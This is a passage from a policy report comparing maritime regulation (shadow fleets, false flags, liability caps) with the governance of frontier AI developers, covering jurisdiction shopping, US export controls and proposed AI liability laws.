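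Mitchell argues that the equipment rules worked because they made violations difficult to commit, as well as easier to detect and punish. A shipyard or surveyor would notice missing ballast tanks before the ship sailed. Inspectors in any later port could also see the problem and detain the ship, which can cost an owner far more than an occasional fine. The rules were also cheap for governments to apply because surveyors already examined ships during construction. By contrast, a captain could decide on every voyage whether to discharge oil at sea, with nobody watching.

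The study measured compliance, not pollution. Separate ballast tanks keep oil and water apart even if the crew is careless, but a washing system helps only if the crew uses it. Equipment rules can also be wasteful. Many shipping states complained that the discharge limits could have protected the sea just as well for less money, but that would have been true only if captains had obeyed the limits. Regulators of AI developers might also get better compliance with safety measures that an inspector can check before a model's release than with limits on what the developer does afterwards.

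### The shadow fleet

All these controls depend on owners wanting to deal with the insurers, customers or ports that apply them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted the insurance and other services their companies could provide for Russian oil. Much of that oil now travels in a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers that have obscure owners and operate outside Western insurance and oversight. Iran uses similar ships.

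Estimates of the fleet's size depend on which ships are counted. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 tankers, or 15 to 20 percent of the world's tanker fleet. The maritime intelligence company Windward counts all vessels in sanctioned trades and found more than 2,100 in early 2026, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026).

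Russia now relies mainly on these ships to export its oil. Sanctioned tankers carried 67 percent of its seaborne crude in September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). France's defence minister puts the shadow fleet's share of all Russian oil exports at 80 percent.

The ships are also old. Between August and November 2026, Windward found 278 Iran-linked ships using fake identities. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) reports that their average age was 26 years, about twice the average for ships on Liberia's register.

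The tanker *Sun*, which European Union forces boarded in August 2026, had substitutes for several of the usual controls. FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026) reports that the ship was built in 2005 and had Turkish owners and managers. Its claimed registration was in Cameroon, and a shipping database listed it as having flown false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025. It was classed by Russia's classification society, which IACS had expelled in 2022.

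When such a ship has an accident, there may be nobody to pay. The registered owner of the *Caroline Bezengi*, which ran aground off Oman in June 2026, had already dissolved. Its flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward by September. FleetLeaks puts the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. If the international oil spill fund pays, companies that hire only well-insured tankers will share the bill.

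One spill cannot establish an accident rate, especially one that an attack may have caused. But the missing owner and insurer are a problem whatever the cause.

### False flags

A ship with a false flag claims to be registered in a country that never registered it. The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), a statement by IMO, explains that criminals create convincing websites, forge certificates and pose as a country's maritime administration. Some of the countries they impersonate do not run an international register. The landlocked Kyrgyz Republic is among the countries that have warned IMO about false flags, according to The Maritime Executive's *Landlocked Central Asian Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*.

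Fraudulent registration first came up at IMO in 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that about 73 ships were fraudulently using its flag (IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*). Almost 40 countries have now reported misuse of their flags. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) gives IMO's latest count as 587 ships, though recent counts differ in what they include.

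| Ships counted | Counted by | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships listed as flying a false flag | IMO | 529 (April 2026) | 587 (November 2026) |
| Ships at risk of using a fake flag | Kpler, a data company | 157 (November 2025) | 354 (October 2026) |
| Tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags | Windward | 285 (end of 2025) | 290 (March 2026) |

False flags have clearly become much more common since 2017, but how fast they are spreading now is less clear. Kpler's figure more than doubled in a year, while Windward's hardly changed in three months. IMO adds ships to its list when it receives reports, so part of the increase may come from better reporting.

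### Boardings and sanctions

On the high seas, a warship can generally board a foreign merchant ship only if the merchant ship's flag state agrees. The law of the sea makes an exception for ships suspected of having no nationality, which can include ships flying false flags. European navies used this exception repeatedly in 2026.

Some of the boardings led to seizures. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers in the first eleven months of the year, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026). Britain's first seizure was the *Smyrtos*, which Royal Marines boarded in the English Channel on 14 June, according to The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026).

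Other ships continued their voyages after being boarded. On 13 November, EU personnel boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false and let it continue (The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026)). On 1 December, Spanish sailors boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, and the EU force let it go after confirming that it had no valid flag. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include the right to seize it for breaking sanctions. The EU force said authorities at the ship's destination might still act, but whether they do depends on where the ship is going.

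Tankers carrying Russian oil rerouted around Ireland after Britain threatened to intercept them, according to The Irish Times' *Irish waters exposed to grave environmental dangers by shadow fleet* (2026). This may have moved the risk of a spill to another coast without reducing it.

Many tankers have responded by joining Russia's own register. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) cites a count of 107 tankers joining since the start of 2025, enlarging the register by 36 percent. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) reports that the pace then increased, with 86 ships joining between the start of July and early October 2026. Over roughly a year, the number of shadow tankers using false flags to deliver Russian oil fell from 120 to 48.

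The boardings may therefore have discouraged false flags without stopping the trade. Ships that really are registered in Russia are much harder to board, and Russian warships have begun to escort some of them. In May 2025 the Estonian navy tried to divert a tanker for inspection, but gave up after Russia sent a fighter jet. Russian registration does at least make clear which government is responsible for a ship, but Russia needs the oil revenue, so it has little reason to keep a substandard tanker in port.

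Sanctions lists have had a similarly limited effect. Britain has sanctioned 655 of the fleet's vessels and the EU 677, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*, but a listed ship can keep sailing if its customers and suppliers do not care about the sanctions. On 4 December 2026, France, Britain and their partners agreed to increase boardings, and some of them plan to check the insurance of tankers passing through their waters. The agreement creates no new legal power to seize ships, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). The European Commission has also proposed a ban on ships insured in Russia, which would need the approval of all 27 member states.

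A paper for the December meeting claimed that these governments' actions had deterred the fleet and caused significant costs and delays. This is plausible, but the trade evidently remains profitable, since the fleet still carries most of Russia's oil.

### New guidance for registries

IMO's legal committee approved guidelines on ship registration in April 2026. The guidelines advise registries to verify who really owns a ship, check its identity number and insurance, and confirm that its previous registry has removed it. They also call for closer oversight of private companies that run registers. They are voluntary, and LISCR reports that governments did not fully agree on how to refer to national sanctions or on some of the checks.

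IMO's count of false flags rose by 58 in the seven months after the committee met, though this is too short a time to judge the guidelines. The guidelines can help an honest registry avoid registering a suspicious ship, but a fraudulent registry will ignore them. Sharing information about genuine registrations could do more, because it lets ports and suppliers spot a forged certificate. Fuel suppliers have a strong reason to check, because they risk sanctions themselves if they sell to a sanctioned ship, and Ship & Bunker reports that they can no longer rely on registration certificates.

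### Why owners could leave

The mainstream controls work as long as an owner loses more by leaving than by complying. In the invented example about steel repairs, the owner stayed with the strict classification society because charterers would have paid 30 percent less for the ship after a switch. If exporters of sanctioned oil pay 30 percent more and ignore the certificate, the owner gains an extra $1.8 million a year by switching and also saves $1.5 million on repairs.

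Lenient registries and doubtful insurers existed long before 2022, but they had fewer large customers. Russia exports about 5.4 million barrels of oil a day by sea, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), which is enough business to support many ships and the companies that serve them. *Sanctions Drive Growth of a Parallel Shipping Economy*, by the shipbroker Broekhuizen (2026), treats the result as a separate economy. ICDS's *Two Fleets, One Market* (2026) describes how the Russian and Iranian fleets also share some infrastructure, so a service set up for one can help the other.

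The sanctions also weakened the safety controls. When Western insurers must refuse a tanker because of its cargo, whatever its condition, the owner loses one of the main reasons to maintain it. The sanctions may still be worthwhile, since their purpose is to reduce Russia's revenue. Similarly, governments that cut an AI developer off from their countries' chips and customers could lose influence over its safety practices if it could find both elsewhere.

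Some owners of sanctioned tankers may soon have a reason to return to mainstream trade. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet* reports that the United States and others are discussing whether to readmit these ships, and that the tanker industry has set out conditions. The amount owners then spend on repairs to qualify would be a good measure of how much they value mainstream insurance and customers.

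## How easily can a frontier AI developer change jurisdiction?

A shipowner can change flag in about a day and keep the same ship, crew and customers. A frontier developer can't do anything quite like that. It could "move" in any of six ways, each of which would free it from different laws. One involves a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

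| Act | Cost and speed | Law that would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporate elsewhere | Mostly legal work, though investors and regulators may have to agree | The law wherever the company has staff, computers or customers |
| Move staff | Slow, and many may refuse to go | Export rules on technology they take with them; the customers' law |
| Train models elsewhere | Quick in rented data centres, years if the company has to build them | Export rules on American chips; the customers' law on the finished model |
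| Serve users from elsewhere | Quick if data centres are available | The users' law, if regulators can enforce it; export rules on the model |
| Withhold a product from a market | Hours, plus the lost sales | Home law, and that market's law on anything the company still sells there |
| Release the weights | Hours, but irreversible, and rivals get the model free | Home law on the developer; each user's own law on the copies |

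Of the ways a developer can change jurisdiction, incorporating abroad is the most like reflagging a ship, but it probably achieves the least. No treaty gives a developer's country of incorporation the exclusive authority that a flag state has over its ships on the high seas, so other countries can regulate what the developer does in their territory. The EU's AI Act, for instance, can bind a provider outside Europe if its system affects the European market.

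Shipowners owe much of their freedom from regulation to the legal privilege of the flag state, and no state has an equivalent privilege over software, however easily software moves. This weakens Nussbaum's argument that if the owners of something as big and trackable as a ship can escape regulation, the owners of software should be able to do so more easily.

Developers may be able to avoid some laws permanently by training a model abroad. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Google Books in *AI regulation*. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and then offered the service in Europe. Because copyright law is territorial, Google avoided European liability for the scanning. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training outside the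 EU.

Releasing a model's weights has no counterpart in shipping. The developer stays where it is, while other people copy the model and run it under whatever law they choose. Because nobody can recall every copy, a released model cannot be detained the way a ship can be in port.

### Why an American developer probably can't leave

To escape the US government's reach, a frontier AI company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block most of this without asking Congress, mainly by using two existing powers.

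The Export Administration Regulations cover advanced AI chips, and a company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it doesn't sell them. If there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Executives who violated the regulations or an order under the Act could go to prison.

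A frontier developer could hardly move abroad in secret. Chip smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand, but the developer would have to move millions. If it abandoned its chips and started again abroad, it would struggle to buy new ones, because chipmakers depend on American equipment and software. Banks that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to turn it away.

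Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the point of view of America's allies. Leicht wrote it just after the Pentagon announced that it would designate the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence contracts. Some Europeans hoped Anthropic would move to Europe.

Leicht points out that Anthropic is bringing about a million chips into use at a single Amazon project, while Europe's entire public stock of AI computing is about 57,000 chips. The ratio of roughly 18 to 1 is crude, because chips differ in power and the European figure leaves out private data centres. But the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" will not open before 2028, so even a determined host country could not close the gap soon. Moving would also disrupt Anthropic's plan to list its shares in New York, where it can raise far more money than in London.

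The US government has used its power over a frontier AI developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure that it complied.

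The Commerce Department's order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, 2026).

The order supports Redwood Research's claim that the president could act quickly. It also weakens one objection to the post, that export rules do not cover model weights, because the Commerce Department treated access to the models as an export. But Anthropic complied at once, so the episode does not show whether such an order would survive a court challenge. The order also gave developers a new reason to want some of their business outside the United States.

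### Replies to the argument

A developer could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in America, as critics of the Redwood Research post have pointed out. But the American government could still cut off its access to those data centres, so the move would not free it from American control.

Another objection is that the US government has allowed chip sales to China and data centres in the Middle East, so it might also tolerate a developer leaving. Redwood Research answers that American companies profit from chip exports, while a departing developer would take its business with it and give the country little in return.

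A gradual departure is harder to rule out. Mistral, a French developer, recruited former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers and bought American chips without the US government objecting. Over several years, where a company installs new chips also matters more than where its existing ones are. Redwood Research expects even a slow exit to provoke a backlash, but no single hire or data centre would look like an exit.

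Leicht recommends a middle course in which allied democracies would host "a sizeable minority" of American developers' computing and business. This would give the hosts some influence over the companies, because a government can shut down a data centre on its own territory. A ship registry has no such influence over owners, who can move their ships to another registry the next day. A developer that built data centres in a lenient country could therefore find it hard to leave if the rules later became stricter.

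### Who could move more easily

These obstacles matter much less to a small company that uses AI than to a company that trains frontier models. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to spread misinformation during a neighbouring country's election. The firm could use a holding company in Bermuda to license a model from Ireland, run it in a rented Brazilian data centre and send the profits to Guernsey. In 2023 the best systems belonged mostly to large companies with a lot to lose, but Nussbaum expected models to become smaller and spread to less careful owners.

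Open-weight models make it easier for a firm to switch to a foreign model, because anyone can download them and the firm does not need the developer's continued cooperation. Some capable ones come from China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries gain no lasting lead by giving up safety rules, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The narrow gap also means that users who dislike one country's safeguards may be able to switch to a foreign model that is nearly as good. No developer would have to relocate, just as cargo can move to a ship under another flag without any shipowner reflagging.

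United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers may move to avoid safety audits, and compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking farther along the coast. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but the article names no developer that has moved for this reason.

### The case for flags of convenience

Some people want countries to compete for AI companies in this way. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* (2025) praises Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups, mostly for their low taxes and simple rules. It argues that governments serve companies better when they have rivals.

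Ship registries differ from restaurants in who bears the risk. A restaurant's customers eat the food themselves, but a registry's customers are shipowners, whose badly supervised ships may pollute someone else's coast. Competition should make registries better at pleasing owners, but not necessarily at protecting anyone else.

Human Progress warns that heavy regulation could drive AI abroad, noting that the American share of the world's registered shipping capacity fell from 50 percent in the 1950s to 0.57 percent. The decline is weak evidence about AI licensing, because shipowners have left national registers mostly to save on crew wages and taxes. Human Progress also suggests Estonia as a haven from regulation, which is a poor example because Estonia has to apply EU law.

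The article is more convincing about start-ups, its main subject. A team of ten with rented computing power could incorporate in Singapore quite cheaply, and competition between jurisdictions on tax and paperwork could help the team without making anyone less safe.

### Regulators and companies as players in a game

Lancieri and colleagues describe the contest between regulators and companies as a three-step game. A government first regulates activity on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still serving customers in the country. If they evade it, the government can accept this or extend its law to conduct abroad.

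Their model has no equations, but the choice between complying and evading can be written as one. Let C be the cost of complying, M the cost of moving the activity, and q the chance that the government later extends its law and makes the company comply anyway. On average, moving is cheaper if

M + qC < C, or M < (1 − q)C

Suppose complying with a law costs $100 million and moving costs $40 million (both figures are invented). Moving then makes sense only if the chance that the law will be extended to cover the company after it moves is below 60 percent. If moving cost $1 million, as it might for a company that only had to change its paperwork, the threshold would be 99 percent. A frontier developer that had to replace its data centres would spend billions, so it would rarely gain by moving to avoid one rule.

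Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. In 2018, for example, Congress passed the CLOUD Act after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe. American companies must now hand over data covered by a warrant wherever they store it.

When several governments are involved, a company can share its gains with a country that offers lenient rules. Lancieri and colleagues call this a form of regulatory capture. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The well-paid jobs they created gave Ireland a reason to keep accommodating them, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives.

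A country that hosted a frontier developer's data centres and staff could earn far more than Liberia does from its ship register, so it might be even more reluctant to offend the company.

The game can end in four ways:

- Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion.
- They agree on common rules.
- Companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere, as Apple did when it put USB-C sockets on all its new iPhones after the EU required them.
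- Rules diverge so much that companies make separate products or leave some markets.

Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly the last of these for AI, with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments increasingly treat AI as a national security issue.

That seems a better guide to frontier AI than a simple race to the bottom, and the June 2026 order fits it well. They also expected developers to come to be limited mainly by access to good data instead of computing power, which would make American control of chips less important. Leicht's figures suggest this had not happened by 2026.

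### Threats, offers and actual moves

Developers have threatened to leave a jurisdiction more often than they have done so. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but it stayed. None of the leading American developers had moved abroad by December 2026.

AI developers withhold products from a jurisdiction much more often than they relocate. Apple and Meta kept some new AI models out of Europe because of what one of them called the "unpredictable nature" of its regulation, and OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 over regulatory questions. A company can withdraw a product quickly and restore it later. The closest parallel in shipping is Shell's decision to keep its tankers out of most American ports after the Oil Pollution Act, which meant giving up that trade.

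After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, other governments tried to attract it. British officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a dual stock listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The June export order prompted a more ambitious offer from Austria, whose state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

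In the letter, Pröll promised legal certainty, market access and capital, and appealed to shared values. Anthropic's conflict was with its own government and had little to do with escaping strict safety rules, so the offer was quite unlike a lenient ship registry's. The situation was closer to the recent departures from Panama's flag, when shipowners were avoiding a political dispute with China.

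Offers like these could still weaken regulation. Leicht suggests that countries that want to attract developers should relax copyright and data protection rules for them, speed up permits for data centres and compete on corporate tax. Most of this would not directly make AI less safe, but the data protection exemptions would leave the people whose data developers use with less protection.

American developers are expanding abroad while remaining based in the United States. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking record amounts of office space in London. This brings more of their staff under British law but does not free the companies from American law.

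Frontier developers based in the United States may also have little to gain by leaving, because the country has become more lenient. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety and transparency rules. In a shorter account of their research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say this may invite companies to shift operations to the United States. The United States would then be the flag of convenience for AI, and most frontier developers are already there.

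### Choosing among American states

Moving to another American state is easier for a developer than moving abroad, because it would not have to export chips or change banks. Nussbaum notes that states already compete for business with lenient rules, as Delaware does for incorporation and South Dakota for trusts, and sees little reason to expect AI to be different.

The clearest threat to change jurisdiction involved OpenAI. In 2025 it wanted to turn its main business into a more conventional for-profit company, which it needed to do to secure $19 billion of funding, according to The Decoder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because a charity controlled OpenAI.

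Stocktwits' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state's attorney general obstructed its for-profit plan. Moving would have been difficult because most of OpenAI's AI researchers were in San Francisco. The company denied that it planned to leave.

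In October 2025 both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead with conditions. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI also promised to stay in California, and that critics doubted the deal's safeguards. The promise suggests that the state thought OpenAI might leave and wanted to prevent it. It is not known whether California accepted weaker conditions as a result. Its attorney general might have approved much the same deal anyway, and Delaware, which did not stand to lose the company's staff, also raised no objection.

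### Can a threat weaken rules by itself?

A threat to relocate can work even if the developer would probably never carry it out. Suppose a state collects $500 million a year in tax from a developer, and legislators think a new safety rule has a 4 percent chance of driving it away (these figures are invented). The expected loss is $20 million a year, which might be enough to defeat a rule whose benefits are uncertain. Legislators can't easily check the 4 percent estimate, and the developer has an incentive to make the risk seem higher.

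Redwood Research and Leicht both think that using a foreign offer as a bargaining tactic should fail against the federal government, because officials know that they could block a departure. Leicht adds that a public offer could backfire, because it would help the administration portray the company as disloyal and force it to refuse the offer.

Developers can also argue, without making any threat, that strict rules at home will let foreign rivals win. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's description of a "global AI competition". Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies used the race to innovate to press California's governor into vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. The governor may have had other reasons, and we cannot tell from a single veto which argument mattered.

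If they are right, competition between jurisdictions weakened a safety rule even though no developer had moved. In shipping, by contrast, traditional maritime states mostly relaxed their tax and crewing rules after owners had already left. Counting relocations would therefore miss some of the effect of competition on AI rules. A better test would be to compare what bills required before and after companies threatened to leave, and to check whether legislators cited the threat as a reason for any changes.

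State governments are probably the most exposed to threats of relocation, because they cannot use export controls to keep a company from leaving. They can, however, make compliance with their rules a condition of selling in the state. A company that moved from California to Texas would then still have to follow California's rules unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

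## What limits on AI developers' liability have been proposed, and how do they compare with shipping's?

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have relieved frontier developers of liability for some of the worst disasters their models could cause. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. The bill offered a liability shield instead of a cap, so a developer that met its conditions would have owed victims nothing. Several 2026 proposals in Congress would instead make developers easier to sue.

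### The Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers models that took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. Its liability shield applies to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

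This definition leaves out some obvious disasters. If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the ordinary law would apply, because a human was involved and nobody used one of the listed weapons. It would also apply to anything below the thresholds, so a negligent developer could owe $900 million for an accident that did that much damage, and nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. The American cap for shipowners has a milder version of this flaw, since it depends on the ship's value after the accident, and an owner can owe less if the ship sinks than if it stays afloat.

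To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these subjects. Because the duty to follow the protocol ended at release, a developer that later stopped monitoring the model would have kept the shield unless its failure was reckless. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated.

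A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the EU AI Act's safety requirements, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with another state's substantially similar rules would also count. Choosing among these options is a little like choosing a flag, although the European and federal options would have brought more outside scrutiny than Illinois's own conditions.

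The shield did not apply if the developer caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), called this a very low bar for companies, because liability for highly dangerous activities usually does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Lior also expected intent to be very hard to prove when AI is involved. The bill does not specify whether victims would have to prove intent or recklessness, or the developer would have to disprove it.

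OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish and follow a safety and child protection plan (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Didech's House version, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also has provisions on whistleblowers and outside audits of large developers. Munis reports that SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI's preferred bill did not deal with children, so the two companies disagreed about more than catastrophes.

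SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Legislators passed another AI bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits but gives victims no right to sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

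### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would require more of developers than SB 3444, in exchange for narrower protection from liability. A developer could volunteer for oversight by a government-authorised private body, which would check that the developer met "a heightened standard of care". In return, victims could not bring tort claims (civil claims for harm) against the developer over its customers' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. The developer would presumably remain liable if an AI agent caused harm without any misuse by a customer, whereas SB 3444 could have excused it.

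Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, arguing that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. The closest equivalent in shipping is the classification society, which shipowners also choose for themselves. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

Lenient certification may be a greater danger under Ball's plan than in shipping. A strict classification society can keep its customers because insurers and charterers care which society a ship uses. Under Ball's plan, every approved body would confer the same legal protection, so developers would have less reason to pick a strict one. Much would depend on the government's willingness to withdraw approval from lenient bodies. A class certificate also does not excuse a shipowner from liability, so a careless survey harms victims less than a careless certification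 would under Ball's plan.

Ball's later draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, puts more emphasis on existing law. One stated aim is to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of holding AI developers accountable. Another is a three-year national "learning period" meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability.

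### The cap's protection without its payments

The table compares both plans with the international conventions on oil spills.

| | Oil spill conventions | SB 3444 | Ball's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum still payable | The loss, up to the cap | Nothing | Nothing for customers' misuse, the full loss otherwise |
| Must victims prove fault? | No | A claim succeeds only if there was intent or recklessness | Depends on existing law |
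| What removes the protection? | Intent, or recklessness with knowledge that damage would probably result | Intent, recklessness or failure to meet the publishing conditions | Presumably losing certification |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, for tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil | No | Not part of the exchange |
| Back-up fund | Yes | No | Not part of the exchange |
| Who can sue? | Victims can sue the owner or its insurer | Nobody can successfully sue a protected developer | Victims of misuse can sue the customer |

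SB 3444 included a test similar to the one that makes the shipowner's cap so hard to break, but not the payment, insurance and fund that accompany the cap on oil spills. Under the bill, victims who couldn't prove recklessness would have had no claim against the developer and no fund to compensate them.

The Illinois test was probably a little easier for victims to meet than the one for ships. Victims must show that a shipowner knew the damage would probably result, whereas American law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial risk, even an unlikely one. That difference could matter for AI, because a developer might release a model knowing that it carried a 2 percent risk of disaster.

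A conditional liability shield can weaken safety less than an unconditional one. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, reducing expected harm by $20 million (the figures are invented). A fully liable developer that could pay for the disaster would buy the measure. So would a developer with a $1 billion liability cap, because it would save $10 million in expected liability. A developer with an unconditional shield would save nothing on liability. But if the shield required the measure, the developer would buy it to avoid being liable for the whole $2 billion. A negligence rule creates a similar incentive, because developers that take enough care avoid liability.

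This works only if someone other than the developer sets the conditions. Under SB 3444, the developer wrote its own protocol and could have left the measure out. Ball's plan is better in this respect because a certifying body would set the standard, provided that competition for customers did not lower it.

### Bills in Congress

The federal proposals of June to October 2026 generally preserve or extend victims' rights to sue, although two of them would override state laws.

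| Proposal | Effect on liability | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Keeps product liability and other common-law claims | Discussion draft |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill (September) | Creates a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | In negotiation |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (October) | Makes developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents | Introduced |
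| CLAIM Act (October) | Makes developers liable even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft |

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. The draft would also require large frontier developers to report safety incidents and submit to audits. It would not limit what victims can recover from developers.

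House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a bill that three senior senators were negotiating in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. It would also override state AI laws, whereas in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Congress let states impose unlimited liability on top of the federal rules. Whether people could still bring ordinary negligence claims in state courts would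 depend on the bill's wording, which the senators had not published by mid-September.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy deals only with hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both the developer and the operator of an AI agent liable under criminal and civil law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Developers could therefore still dispute whether they were at fault.

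Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue them. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

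Of the four proposals, the CLAIM draft is the closest to the oil spill conventions on proof of fault. Trahan's summary of the June draft does not mention the conventions' other main features, which are a cap, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and neither do published accounts of the other three proposals. Without a cap, developers would owe the full loss whenever they were liable, and no test for lifting the cap would be needed. Victims of a developer that could not pay would still go uncompensated.

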